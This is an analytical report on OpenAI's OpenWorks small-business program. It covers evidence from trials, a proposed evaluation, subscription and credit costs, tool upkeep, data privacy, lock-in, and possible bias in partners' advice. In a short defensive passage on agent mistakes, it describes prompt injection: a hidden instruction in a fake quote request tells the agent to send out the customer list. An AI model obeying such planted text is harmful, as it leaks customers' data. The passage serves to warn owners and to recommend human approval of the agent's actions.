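The researchers could not detect an average effect on revenue and profit, and the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports the same. But owners whose businesses were already doing well gained just over 15%, while those whose businesses were doing badly ended up about 8% worse off. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed and how they carried it out.

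The trial is now mostly out of date as a test of AI. It used GPT-4, which has long been surpassed, and the assistant could only give advice, whereas ChatGPT Work can carry out a good part of it. The result about owners' judgment may last longer. If an AI gives the owner of a struggling restaurant nine sensible suggestions and one to cut prices by 15%, she may be desperate enough for customers to pick the price cut and lose money on every meal. A partner who understands restaurants could talk her out of it, which is a reason to send a person as well as software.

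A 2026 trial tested a different kind of help, which was showing companies where they could use AI. *Mapping AI into Production*, by Kim, Kim and Koning, studied 515 high-growth startups. According to Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, the startups were in a three-month online accelerator, a program that supports young companies. Some were told how other companies had reorganized their work around AI, which prompted them to look for uses in more parts of their own business. Those startups found 44% more uses than the rest, mainly in product development and strategy.

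The "mapping problem" is the researchers' term for the difficulty of discovering where AI is valuable in a business. Nielsen interprets the trial as evidence that profiting from AI depends mainly on redesigning how work is done, and less on access to AI or good prompts. This fits OpenAI's argument that the technology is ready but businesses don't know how to use it. It also suggests that some of the small businesses that told the Federal Reserve Banks that AI was "not applicable" might change their minds after seeing how a similar business uses it.

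However, the startups were very different from the businesses in OpenWorks, which excludes software companies and those with venture capital. A startup can often change its product and its staff's jobs within a month. A restaurant is harder to change because it has a lease, a fixed kitchen and a lunch rush, and its owner may have no time to look for new uses for AI, even with good examples.

The trial also raises the question of whether OpenWorks needs partners to help owners find uses for AI. Examples from other companies are cheap to share. If a florist can find most of her possible uses of AI by reading how ten other florists use it, OpenAI could send her those examples and the partner could spend their time building. Partners would then be most valuable to owners who already know what they want but can't set it up.

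Finding more uses for AI is also only a start. Harvard Business School, in its summary of the trial, advises leaders to ask which parts of their organization need redesign rather than optimization. For example, a partner could help a restaurant use AI to answer reservation emails faster, or could add online booking so that most customers don't need to email. The booking page might save more time and need no AI once it is running.

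Other trials measure how AI affects sales when a large company builds it into its own service. Fang, Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, ran randomized experiments on an online retail platform with millions of users and products, enough to measure even very small changes in sales. Such experiments test AI rather than advice, so they can show whether AI helps a platform sell more, but not whether a shop owner would set it up well or keep using it after an expert's visit.

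### American shops and newer AI

The percentage gains from these trials probably carry over to the United States better than the dollar amounts. An extra $100 a month was a good result in Nigeria, but at that rate an American business would need more than three years to gain the $4,000 that OpenAI pays for two days of help. A café that makes $60,000 a year would gain $6,000 a year from a 10% increase, which would cover the cost within a year.

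Even in percentage terms, there are reasons to expect smaller gains. Many American shops already have an accountant, a payroll service and software that tracks their sales, so a consultant will find fewer basic problems to fix. Part of the growth in Colombia seems to have come from exports, which are not an option for a hairdresser. The Colombian companies also competed mostly with imports, whereas two restaurants on the same street that both use AI to write better advertisements may mostly take customers from one another.

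The closest American evidence comes from management training in the 1940s. Iacovone and colleagues cite research that found companies' gains from this training grew over a decade. The research did not use a lottery and the training did not involve AI, but the findings suggest that companies in a rich country can gain from learning better management.

Hours of help are also a less useful comparison when the help includes an AI tool. A consultant's work stops when the consultant leaves, unless the owner takes it over, but a workflow set up by an OpenWorks partner can go on drafting quotes every day, rather like the Nigerian specialist who came each week. Two days spent building a good tool could therefore be worth more than two days of advice, as long as somebody at the business can keep the tool working.

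AI has improved since these trials. Better models make a partner more valuable because the finished tool is more useful, but less valuable because an owner can more easily build the tool without help. By 2028, a café owner might describe her ordering problem to an AI agent and have it set everything up by the evening. Any trial of the program should therefore compare businesses that get a partner with businesses that have the same AI but no partner.

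### A trial that OpenWorks could run

OpenAI is well placed to run such a trial, because partners probably won't be able to visit every business that applies in the larger cities. It could replace its normal selection with a lottery among eligible applicants.

Each owner would first name one task to improve and report how long it takes, along with the previous year's profit. A research group independent of OpenAI would then draw lots within each community and type of business, so that it compares Houston restaurants with other Houston restaurants. Every business would get three months of ChatGPT Business and a collection of examples from similar businesses. The winners would also get visits from a partner. The others would get their visits a year later, which would give them a reason to keep answering questions.

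After 12 months, the researchers would compare the businesses' profits, preferably using tax returns or accounting software. They would also compare the hours staff spend on the chosen task, including checking and correcting the AI's work, and whether each business still uses AI for that task every week. They would count every business in the group the lottery assigned it to, even if its owner cancelled the visits. They should publish their plan in advance so that nobody can pick the most flattering result afterwards.

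Owners who know that a partner is coming next year may put off setting up AI themselves, which would make the visits look more effective than they are. Also, if a bakery with a partner takes customers from a bakery in the comparison group, the difference between them will exaggerate the benefit to the town. The researchers could reduce this second problem by entering close competitors in the draw as a pair, so that both get help or neither does.

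The number of businesses the trial needs depends on how much they differ from one another. For two groups of equal size, a common rule is:

businesses per group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ smallest difference worth detecting)²

The standard deviation measures how widely the businesses' results vary. A trial of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Detecting a difference half as large requires a trial four times the size. The table applies the rule to several cases. Its first row uses the monthly profits of the comparison group in Mexico, which averaged $11,460 with a standard deviation of $97,044. The other rows use assumed standard deviations.

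| Result | Standard deviation | Difference to detect | Businesses per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, with businesses as varied as in Mexico | 8.5 times average profit | 10% of average profit | About 115,000 | About 230,000 |
| Profit, with businesses of similar size | Equal to average profit | 10% of average profit | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Profit, with businesses of similar size | Equal to average profit | 20% of average profit | 400 | 800 |
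| Hours a week on the chosen task | 4 hours | 1 hour | 256 | 512 |
| Weekly use after 12 months | 50 percentage points | 20 percentage points, such as 60% instead of 40% | 100 | 200 |

Mixing corner shops with companies that have 200 employees would make it almost impossible to measure the effect on profit. The researchers should set an upper limit on size or compare percentage changes. If the correlation between one year's profit and the next is 0.7, accounting for each business's earlier profit would also cut the number of businesses the trial needs by about half.

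Owners who drop out would push the number of businesses a trial needs back up. In Mexico, only 53% of the businesses offered help took it. At that rate, a trial needs about 3.5 times as many businesses as it would if all of them took the help, to detect the same benefit among those that do. Fewer owners should drop out of OpenWorks because it is free, though some companies also left the free consulting in Colombia, where 46 of 53 completed the individual program and 36 of 53 completed the group program. Lack of time was one of the main reasons for leaving.

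With 20 partners spending two days on each business, OpenWorks could help about 480 businesses in a year. If 480 others formed the comparison group and nobody dropped out, the trial could detect a difference of about 45 minutes a week in time spent on the chosen task, and a difference of about nine percentage points in continued use. It could also detect a profit gain of about 18%, or 13% with good profit figures from the year before.

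That could be too imprecise to show whether the program is worth its cost. For a café that makes $60,000 a year, a gain of about 6.7% would cover the $4,000 cost of two days within a year, but a trial would need more than 1,800 businesses in each group to detect it, even with good earlier figures. The 20 partners would need nearly four years to visit that many. OpenAI could reach that number sooner by recruiting more partners. In the meantime, a one-year trial would show whether owners save time and still use what the partner built.

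## What the help costs a business later

Under OpenWorks, OpenAI pays for the partner's time and for three months of ChatGPT Business. The business's owner and employees spend some of their own time on the program from the first visit. After the third month, the business also has to maintain whatever the partner built and pay for ChatGPT Business if it keeps the subscription.

### The subscription

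A Standard seat in ChatGPT Business costs $25 a month, or $20 a month if the business pays annually, according to OpenAI's *Managing billing and seats in ChatGPT Business*. A Premium seat costs $125 a month, or $100 a month if paid annually, and allows more use of ChatGPT Work and Codex. OpenAI required at least two seats in July, when TechInformed covered the plan, but a business can now start with one.

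OpenAI has not published the renewal terms for the three free months in OpenWorks. Its ordinary trial covers up to five Standard seats for one month, then becomes a paid subscription unless the owner cancels. A business in OpenWorks should probably expect the same and put the end date in its calendar, because OpenAI rarely refunds unused seats. The business should also ask whether the offer limits the number of seats.

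Suppose a garden shop has an owner and four employees, each with a Standard seat, and an hour of work costs the shop $20. At the monthly price, the free period is worth $375. Two days with a partner would cost OpenAI $4,000 at the full stipend rate, more than ten times as much, so nearly all the offer's value is in the visits. The table shows what the shop would pay afterwards.

| Seats | Cost per month | Cost per year | Hours to save each month |
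|---|---|---|---|
| Five Standard, monthly plan | $125 | $1,500 | 6.25 |
| Five Standard, annual plan | $100 | $1,200 | 5 |
| Two Standard, monthly plan | $50 | $600 | 2.5 |
| Four Standard and one Premium, monthly plan | $225 | $2,700 | 11.25 |

To cover the cost of five Standard seats on the monthly plan, each person has to save about 17 minutes a week. That is easy to do if everyone uses ChatGPT. If only the owner and the bookkeeper use it, the shop needs only two seats.

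The hours in the table exclude time spent checking the AI's work. Checking 40 quotes a week at two minutes each takes nearly six hours a month, so the tool has to save about 12 hours a month to make up for the checking and cover the cost of the five seats. The shop also has to put the saved time to use, because an assistant who finishes the stock count early but stays until closing earns the same wages as before.

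The annual plan is cheaper only if the shop keeps it for about ten months or more, so an owner who is still unsure is better off paying monthly at first. The annual plan also suits seasonal staff poorly. If a shop's annual plan starts in January and it adds two seats for April to August, it pays $360 because it must keep them through December. Paying monthly for only those five months would cost $250.

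When an employee leaves, OpenAI keeps charging for that person's seat until the owner reduces the number of seats the business pays for. Removing the employee from the workspace (the business's shared account) only frees the seat for someone else.

### Usage limits and credits

Each seat includes a limited amount of work by the agent and Codex. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* estimates that a Standard seat allows 15 to 150 messages in any five hours with GPT-6 Sol, or 5 to 45 with GPT-6 Astra, which uses up the allowance faster. The ranges are wide because long tasks use more of the allowance than short ones. At the low end, an office manager who gave GPT-6 Sol 20 long jobs in a morning would reach the limit before they were all done. A weekly limit also applies.

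These limits change in December 2026, when ChatGPT and Codex begin drawing on one shared allowance, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI exempts quick "Instant" chat and predicts that most users won't have to wait more often than before (*Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*). But it has not disclosed the size of the new allowance (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*). In November, OpenAI also told Codex users that it had been undercounting the usage from some requests to its newest models. They now reach their limits sooner at the same price, according to Gupta (2026, *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*).

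The earliest OpenWorks businesses could overestimate how much work their regular weekly allowance will cover. Workspaces that open between November 23 and December 7 get double the allowance until the end of the year, so a workflow that runs smoothly in December could use up the regular allowance and stop midweek in January.

When the allowance runs out, the business can wait, upgrade a seat or buy credits. Credits are optional, and everyone in the workspace draws on the same pool. They last for 12 months after purchase in the United States, and OpenAI generally doesn't refund them, according to OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*. For ChatGPT Work and Codex, leaving aside a discount for text that the model has recently read, the charge is:

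credits = (tokens read × reading rate + tokens written × writing rate) ÷ 1,000,000

Suppose an agent reads 20,000 tokens of price lists and old quotes and writes 1,000 tokens to draft one new quote. OpenAI charges 50 credits per million tokens read and 250 per million written for GPT-6.2 Sol, so the quote costs 1.25 credits. GPT-6.2 Astra's rates are 200 and 1,000 credits, so the same quote costs 5. An agent often reads the same material several times, so the real cost could be higher. A partner who tests whether the cheaper model is good enough could save the business a lot over a year.

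If a business has bought no credits, the agent stops working, but the business won't get a surprise bill. It could get one if the owner turns on automatic reload, which buys more credits whenever the balance runs low. These purchases have no cap if the owner leaves the monthly limit blank, according to OpenAI's *Managing credits and spend controls in ChatGPT Business*. Individual employees also have no spending limit by default. A scheduled task that gets stuck and keeps retrying overnight could become expensive, so it is safer to set both limits before turning on automatic reload.

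### Keeping a tool working

Even a well-made tool needs some upkeep, because other companies change the things it depends on. Three kinds of change are likely within a year or two.

The first is a new price file. Suppose the plumbing company's supplier starts listing valves by the box of ten. A program written for single-valve prices may run without an error and put ten times the right amount into every quote. ChatGPT Work might or might not detect the word "box". After each new file, someone should look up three familiar products and compare their prices with the supplier's website. The check takes five minutes and needs no technical knowledge.

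A connected application can also change. The accounting software, for example, might require a new sign-in, rename a field or close the connection the tool uses. The tool may also lose its access when the employee who authorized it leaves, and the owner can reduce that risk by authorizing the connections herself. These failures are usually easy to notice because the work stops.

Finally, OpenAI replaces its models every few months. In ChatGPT's model menu, GPT-6 replaced the "Latest" option, and OpenAI moved everyone who had chosen "Latest" to the new model, but people who had picked GPT-5.6 Sol kept it. In Codex, users who sign in with a ChatGPT account can no longer choose GPT-5.4. The new models are generally better and sometimes cheaper. GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, costs half as many credits per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a better model can do a job differently, such as by rounding prices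 that the old one left alone. The business could keep ten old requests with their correct quotes and run them again after each change to check for such differences.

How much trouble these changes cause, and who can fix it, depends on what the partner built.

| What the partner leaves | Example | What usually breaks it | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A saved prompt | Instructions for writing a weekly advertisement | A new model that writes in a different style | Anyone who can edit a paragraph |
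| A connected workflow | ChatGPT Work reads requests by email and drafts quotes | An expired sign-in, a changed application or a used-up allowance | A trained employee, with the owner for permissions |
| A program written with Codex | A page that takes cake orders | A changed file, a failed connection or a lapsed hosting account | An employee using Codex, if the business has the code and passwords; otherwise a programmer |

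A program that doesn't use an AI model once it is finished, such as a script that tidies a spreadsheet, can keep running after the subscription ends, and a new model can't affect it. A program that sends requests to an OpenAI model usually does so through the company's API, which lets software connect to the model. OpenAI bills API use separately from subscription seats, according to its *ChatGPT Business overview*. OpenAI's pricing page advertises up to $500 a month in API credits for a workspace, so an owner may want to ask whether hers qualifies and for how long.

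Codex can probably repair most small faults in a program it wrote. A shop without technical staff will find it harder to notice the fault and tell whether the repair worked. An employee who sat beside the partner may be able to do both, as in the hardware store example. If nobody can, the shop has to hire help. Three hours from a freelancer at $100 an hour would cost $300, as much as 15 hours of the garden shop's own labor.

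### What happens to the data

A workflow that drafts quotes may need access to customers' names, addresses and past orders. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on this data. According to TechInformed, it does so only if a user opts in through a feedback feature. The owner should therefore tell employees not to share conversations that contain customer records when they rate an answer.

A promise not to train on data doesn't rule out storing it. OpenAI offers "zero data retention", which means it doesn't keep data after processing it, only through larger contracts. It also limits business associate agreements to those contracts. US health privacy law generally requires such an agreement before a supplier handles patient records for a clinic. An independent dentist appears to qualify for OpenWorks, and a partner could help her write advertisements or compare glove prices, but the partner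 should not connect ChatGPT Business to her patient files.

Apps and plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other software, are on by default in a Business workspace. However, ChatGPT cannot access an application until a user signs in to it or an administrator authorizes it. Administrators can also turn applications off and, for some, restrict what ChatGPT may do or require approval first.

In a five-person shop, the administrator is usually the owner, who may never have opened the settings page. A partner could go through it with her in half an hour, turning off everything the chosen project doesn't need. For the plumbing company, ChatGPT might need to read one email folder and the price list, but it doesn't need access to payroll or the bank account.

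The protections also apply only when people use the business account. If the owner cancels after three months and the staff keep pasting customer emails into their personal accounts, the ChatGPT Business terms no longer apply. A business that decides not to pay should tell its staff what they may still put into ChatGPT.

### Mistakes by the agent

Because ChatGPT Work carries out tasks itself, it can act on its own mistakes. It might send one customer's quote to another or order 400 bags of compost when the shop wanted 40. It may also be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a stranger hides instructions for the AI in an email or a document. A fake request for a quote could contain a hidden instruction to reply with the customer list.

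The best protection for a small shop is to let the agent prepare things and have a person send them. TechInformed reports that users of ChatGPT Work can review its progress and approve important actions. Approval helps only if the person reads what they approve, which becomes less likely after 200 correct quotes in a row. Carefully checking every quote above $1,000 and a few of the smaller ones may be better than glancing at them all.

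The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, has published voluntary guidance on the risks of generative AI. TechInformed lists several of its recommendations, which a shop could adapt on a single page:

- Document the intended uses: the agent may draft quotes and orders, but not send them.
- Keep an inventory: list each AI tool, whose account it runs under and what it can open.
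- Decide who handles an incident: one named person disconnects the tool and contacts any affected customers.
- Assess outside suppliers: read the data terms of the connected applications as well as OpenAI's.
- Plan a fallback: keep a current price list and a blank quote form for days when the tool is down.

The partner could fill in most of this page on the last visit, since they know the tool best. None of it requires a programmer, but someone has to update it when the business adds another tool.

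### Leaving ChatGPT

Lock-in is the cost and trouble of leaving a supplier once a business has built its work around that supplier's product. The monthly ChatGPT Business plan has no long contract, and the owner can cancel it in the billing settings. Most of the cost of leaving comes from replacing what the business has built.

The business's original records are the easiest to keep when the ChatGPT subscription ends, because products in Shopify, invoices in the accounting software and files in Dropbox stay where they are. OpenAI also states that Business customers own and control their data. An employee can copy saved prompts into a document and use them with another company's AI, perhaps after a little editing. A program can move too if the business has the code and controls the account where it runs.

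A connected workflow is harder to move to another supplier. The business can copy the written instructions, but it would have to reauthorize each application, set up the schedule and approvals again, and test the result with the new supplier's model. ChatGPT's memory of how the owner writes and works may be no use in the new tool, which the staff would also have to learn.

The owner should collect everything from the workspace before the subscription ends. Cancellation normally takes effect at the end of the billing period, when OpenAI deactivates the workspace. Deactivation does not delete the data, but nobody can use it until the owner reactivates the workspace, and a new workspace starts empty. OpenAI may let the owner reactivate with a single seat, so recovering a forgotten prompt could cost as little as $25, plus any unpaid bill. Colleagues can't see an employee's private chats unless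 the employee shares them. If the office manager built the quoting workflow in a private chat, the owner should make sure the manager shares or copies it before leaving the company.

Even a modest rebuilding cost can make a cheaper competitor unattractive. Suppose a freelancer would charge $1,600 for the two days needed to rebuild the garden shop's workflows elsewhere. A supplier that charged $5 less per seat each month would save the shop $300 a year, so the move would take more than five years to pay for itself. If OpenAI raised its monthly price by $10 a seat, the shop would pay $600 more a year, and switching to a supplier at the old price would still take over two and a half years to pay for itself.

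Good records would reduce this cost. If the partner leaves a page that describes each step of a workflow, the files it uses and ten examples of correct results, another company's agent could probably do much of the rebuilding. If that cut the freelancer's work to four hours, the move would cost $400, and the savings from the cheaper supplier would cover it in 16 months.

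## What OpenAI gains and whether the advice can be impartial

OpenAI pays the advisers, and a business that keeps ChatGPT Business after the three free months starts paying OpenAI. Faisal says every small business that learns to run on ChatGPT is a potential customer. OpenAI could also learn how small businesses work and win some public goodwill. The more it stands to earn from these businesses, the more reason it has to steer them toward its own products.

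### New subscribers

OpenAI would recover the cost of the visits slowly through subscriptions, for example if it spent $4,000 on two days of a partner's time and the business then subscribed at the monthly price.

| What the business keeps | Revenue per year | Time to earn $4,000 if every business subscribes | If one in three subscribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Standard seats | $600 | 6 years 8 months | 20 years |
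| Five Standard seats | $1,500 | 2 years 8 months | 8 years |
| Four Standard seats and one Premium | $2,700 | 1 year 6 months | 4 years 5 months |

The real wait would probably be longer, because OpenAI also pays for the computing behind each seat and some of these owners would have subscribed without a visit. Subscribers from the monthly workshops would shorten the wait a little.

OpenAI needs revenue. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). But its losses are also growing, and Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, cites the Wall Street Journal's view that it "remains far off from profitability". OpenWorks is far too small to change that. Full stipends for 20 partners cost $1.92 million a year, which OpenAI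 takes in about every 25 minutes at its third-quarter rate.

The pilot makes more sense as a test of a sales method. If the partners' experience helped OpenAI persuade 10,000 other businesses to buy two seats each, those seats would bring in $6 million a year. TechRadar made a similar point about the July program, writing that small and medium-sized businesses offer OpenAI "major volume" because they make up about 99% of the private sector worldwide. That figure must be a share of companies, not of spending, but it explains OpenAI's interest in small businesses.

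Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in November that business customers supply half of the company's revenue, after revenue from them doubled in one quarter, according to *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 21世纪经济报道. She also said that the small-business side grew quickly, but accounts of the remark differ. According to 杨's *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (2026), it grew more in the third quarter than in the previous six quarters combined. The newspaper's version omits "combined", which would mean only that it grew faster than in any of those quarters. Neither report gives an amount or the number of small businesses that pay.

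Existing customers may also pay more. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI's own researchers. Between April 20 and November 22, 2026, the average active business user's weekly requests to OpenAI's most advanced models rose 3.5-fold, while total requests rose only 1.4-fold. The most advanced models use up a seat's allowance faster, so a business that followed this pattern might buy credits or a Premium seat. But the study includes large companies on the Enterprise plan, and technical staff used these models more than people in sales or administration, so use at a small business such as a bakery may grow much less.

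### Advertising in ChatGPT

Help with advertising could be worth more to OpenAI than the seats. A partner may help launch an ad campaign, but OpenAI's program page does not specify where the ads would run. They could run on Google, on Instagram, in the local paper or in ChatGPT, where OpenAI now sells ads. According to the software vendor Rework, OpenAI dropped a $50,000 minimum in May 2026, which opened the ads to businesses of any size.

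ChatGPT's advertising sales passed a rate of $1 billion a year in August, and it has 100,000 advertisers, according to *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents* (Constantin, 2026). That averages roughly $10,000 a year per advertiser, although big brands presumably account for much of the total. A shop that spent $300 a month on ChatGPT ads would pay OpenAI more than twice what five Standard seats cost.

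EMARKETER's *OpenAI targets small businesses with latest ad updates* describes small businesses as attractive advertisers because they care more about measurable results than large companies do, are more willing to try cheap new channels, and worry less about what appears next to their ads. But EMARKETER adds that OpenAI still has to show that its ads lead to local actions beyond clicks. A partner who recommended the ads to a restaurant would therefore be recommending something fairly unproven for that kind of business.

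On November 10, less than two weeks before OpenWorks, OpenAI also began letting businesses claim a profile in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT* explains that owners can manage their information and see how people engage with it. Some American online businesses can add an agent that talks to customers, and Constantin reports that they can pay to have an ad lead to the same agent. Most restaurants and hairdressers can't add the agent yet, but a partner could reasonably spend ten minutes helping any of them correct their details.

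OpenAI says that paying does not change how often ChatGPT recommends a business. That promise covers ChatGPT's answers but not a partner's advice. OpenAI has not said whether partners should promote its ads. If a partner suggests buying them, an owner should ask how her current customers found her. If most of them noticed the business while walking past, she may get more from spending the money on a better sign.

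### What partners could learn for OpenAI

There is good evidence that OpenAI wants to learn from small businesses. Its report on the Small Business Jam describes volunteers from its research, product and engineering teams leaving with "a deeper understanding of user needs". When it launched the July program, OpenAI told owners that their comments would help shape its product plans. Neither document mentions a product change that came from an owner's comment, so it is harder to tell how much OpenAI has learned.

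OpenAI can already study customers through their use of ChatGPT. The study of business users compared 19 departments, such as engineering, IT and sales, but a florist with two employees has no departments. Usage records also cover only the requests people make, so they can't show why a garage's mechanics never use ChatGPT. A partner who spends a day there might notice that the only computer is in the office and the mechanics' hands are covered in oil.

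This may be the most valuable thing OpenAI gets, since it could build one good lesson into a product that millions of people use. Owners would benefit too. However, OpenAI has published nothing on whether partners report back to it or what their reports may include. An owner would probably not mind a partner reporting that suppliers' price lists are hard for the agent to read, but she might mind if the report included her profit margins.

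### Goodwill

The evidence for a public relations motive is indirect but fairly strong. OpenAI announced its partnership with America's SBDC and published its analysis of the four million entrepreneurs under Global Affairs, the department that also signed the report on the Jam. When it announced the Jam, OpenAI wrote that it wanted the gains from AI to "reach Main Street, not just the largest companies". A company that wants friendly legislation would clearly benefit from having shop owners in 20 communities who can describe how AI helped them.

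OpenAI's broad trademark application for the OpenWorks name is weaker evidence. The charitable work it lists includes volunteer programs, community service projects and raising public awareness of AI's effects, according to Nebula.

Wanting goodwill doesn't make OpenAI's advice worse and may even make it more honest, because a local news story about a partner who talked a struggling café into useless subscriptions would hurt OpenAI more than the café's money would help it. The greater risk is that the program will favor businesses that make charming stories, such as a shop that sells miniatures, over ones with far more paperwork, such as a company that empties septic tanks.

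### The argument that the advice will be biased

The charge of bias has three premises and a conclusion:

1. OpenAI pays the partner, and it also sells ChatGPT.
2. The free help comes with a ChatGPT subscription.
3. Most owners can't easily judge the alternatives.
4. Partners will therefore favor ChatGPT, even where another tool, or no AI at all, would serve the business better.

OpenAI does pay its partners, but the stipend appears to be flat. The published terms mention no commission, so a partner seems to earn the same whether or not the owner subscribes. Partners work for OpenAI only about five days a month, so most will need other income, and a consultant in a city the size of Fargo who gives bad advice may lose paying clients.

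That is a good reply, but it has two gaps. OpenAI decides whose stipend continues, so it could favor partners who get the businesses they advise to subscribe, even if the agreement includes no commission. Partners can also be biased without a financial motive. People who apply to an OpenAI program probably like ChatGPT and know it better than its competitors, and they will tend to suggest what they know.

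The subscription does little harm to a business that needs an AI tool anyway. Several companies' models can draft a decent quote, so an owner who starts with ChatGPT because it is free probably loses little. The program also promises practice with tools the business already uses, which should leave room for other companies' software.

The more expensive mistake is to use AI where ordinary software would do. Suppose a dog groomer loses several appointments a week because customers forget them. The partner sets up ChatGPT Work to read her calendar each evening and write to the next day's customers. It works and she is delighted, but she now pays at least $25 a month for reminders that the booking software she already pays for could send if someone turned them on.

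This example also shows that owners can't always judge the advice, even though, as the usual defense points out, they choose the project and know their own business. The groomer chose the right problem and can see that fewer customers forget, but because nothing has gone wrong, she can't tell that a simpler solution was available. She will therefore recommend the partner to her friends, so the partner's need to protect its reputation protects her less than it seems to.

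She could get a second opinion from her accountant, another groomer or an SBDC adviser, although OpenAI now trains some SBDC advisers and gives them ChatGPT Plus.

Gene Marks, a technology consultant, told ASBN that most small businesses don't need more AI tools and should connect the ones they have to their data and workflows. Even sound general advice like this leaves a partner a good deal of discretion. A partner could follow it by turning on the groomer's reminders, or by connecting her calendar, email and customer list with ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI sells.

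The program also aims to leave staff able to run the tool without the partner. This protects the business from a common abuse, where a consultant builds something only the consultant can maintain. It gives less protection against dependence on OpenAI, because a team can run a ChatGPT workflow without help and still pay OpenAI for years. Only something like a finished Codex script, which needs no AI model to run, would make the business independent of both the partner and OpenAI.

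The best defense of OpenAI may be that it has little to gain from bias at this scale. If a third of 480 businesses kept five seats each, they would pay $240,000 a year, which is trivial for OpenAI and too little to justify risking a scandal. That could change if the program grew to thousands of partners and a sales team began setting targets for them.

The advice is therefore likely to be biased toward AI in general and ChatGPT in particular, but it doesn't follow that this bias will often do much damage. An unnecessary seat costs a few hundred dollars a year. Advertising is a more serious worry because an owner can spend far more on it, and poor results are easy to blame on the season.

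The public terms neither allow nor forbid recommending a rival's product, and a clear rule would help. An owner can test a partner's impartiality by asking what the partner would suggest if ChatGPT didn't exist. OpenAI could help others judge the program's advice by publishing how many projects ended with another company's tool or with no AI at all. If that number were zero after 480 projects, it would be hard to believe that ChatGPT had been the best choice every time.

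### A fund that lets people choose

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, already has such a rule for its own grants. Its People-First AI Fund is giving $50 million to 163 American nonprofits in 2026, an average of about $307,000 each, according to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The money is unrestricted and the fund is "product-agnostic", meaning grantees may use any company's tools or none.

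The Nashville Jazz Workshop, a grantee, plans to make its concert archive searchable and to explore an AI companion that introduces newcomers to jazz. It could buy the software from Google, pay a local programmer, or decide that the companion is a bad idea. Nashville is also one of the OpenWorks communities. By contrast, a guitar shop there that joined OpenWorks would get a partner's time and a ChatGPT subscription, and it couldn't exchange either for something else.

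The fund isn't perfectly neutral. The Foundation owns part of OpenAI and chose organizations that are exploring AI, and a few of the grantees had received money before, so others may hope to be funded again. The fund also solves a different problem from OpenWorks. A legal aid office with a director and a budget can compare suppliers, but a guitar shop owner with $4,000 in cash would have to find a good consultant without knowing how to recognize one. OpenWorks at least does that search for the owner.

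OpenAI could still borrow the rule by letting each business spend the value of the free subscription, $375 for five seats over three months, on any AI product. For 480 businesses, that would cost $180,000 a year, less than a tenth of the stipends. It would be unusual for a company to help its competitors this way, but it would address much of the criticism of the subscription. The partner would still have to be willing to mention competing products.

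### Local consultants

OpenWorks could be either a competitor or a client for an independent consultant who sets up software for small businesses. One who becomes a partner gets up to $8,000 a month, can mention OpenAI's name, and is introduced to dozens of owners at the workshops. Another consultant in the same town who was turned down has to charge for work that the partner offers businesses for free.

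The sums are probably small during the pilot. Suppose a partner helps 24 businesses a year, and one in ten would otherwise have paid a freelancer $1,600 for two days' work. Local freelancers would lose about $3,800 a year in total. If a quarter of the 24 businesses then paid $800 for another day of help, the extra work would come to $4,800. Both shares are guesses, but under these assumptions the program could bring consultants slightly more work than it takes away, because most owners who accept free help would never have hired anyone.

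If OpenAI lets partners sell to the businesses they have helped, those partners will have a large advantage over other local consultants. If it doesn't, any further work should go to other consultants, provided that the partner refers the owner to one. Free help could also lower what owners expect to pay. An owner who got two good days of help for free may be reluctant to pay $800 for a third.

Large consultancies are unlikely to lose much business to OpenWorks, since they rarely work for businesses as small as cafés. A solo consultant's business is far smaller than the companies OpenAI wants for its Partner Network, so OpenWorks may be the consultant's best chance of being paid by OpenAI.

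### Published reactions

Few people had commented on OpenWorks in print by early December 2026. Faisal gives the clearest opinion, a mixed one. He points out what OpenAI stands to gain, but he also calls the offer a rare one for small businesses, with help from "someone who actually shows up".

The headline of TechRadar's article on the July program is more skeptical than the text, which mostly describes the training and software on offer. Marks's remark about AI tools, which ASBN repeated in its article on the July program, is the closest thing to a comment from a working consultant, but it was not about OpenWorks. Most of the owners who have spoken publicly about OpenWorks are in OpenAI's launch examples, so there are hardly any independent accounts of what a partner's visit is like.
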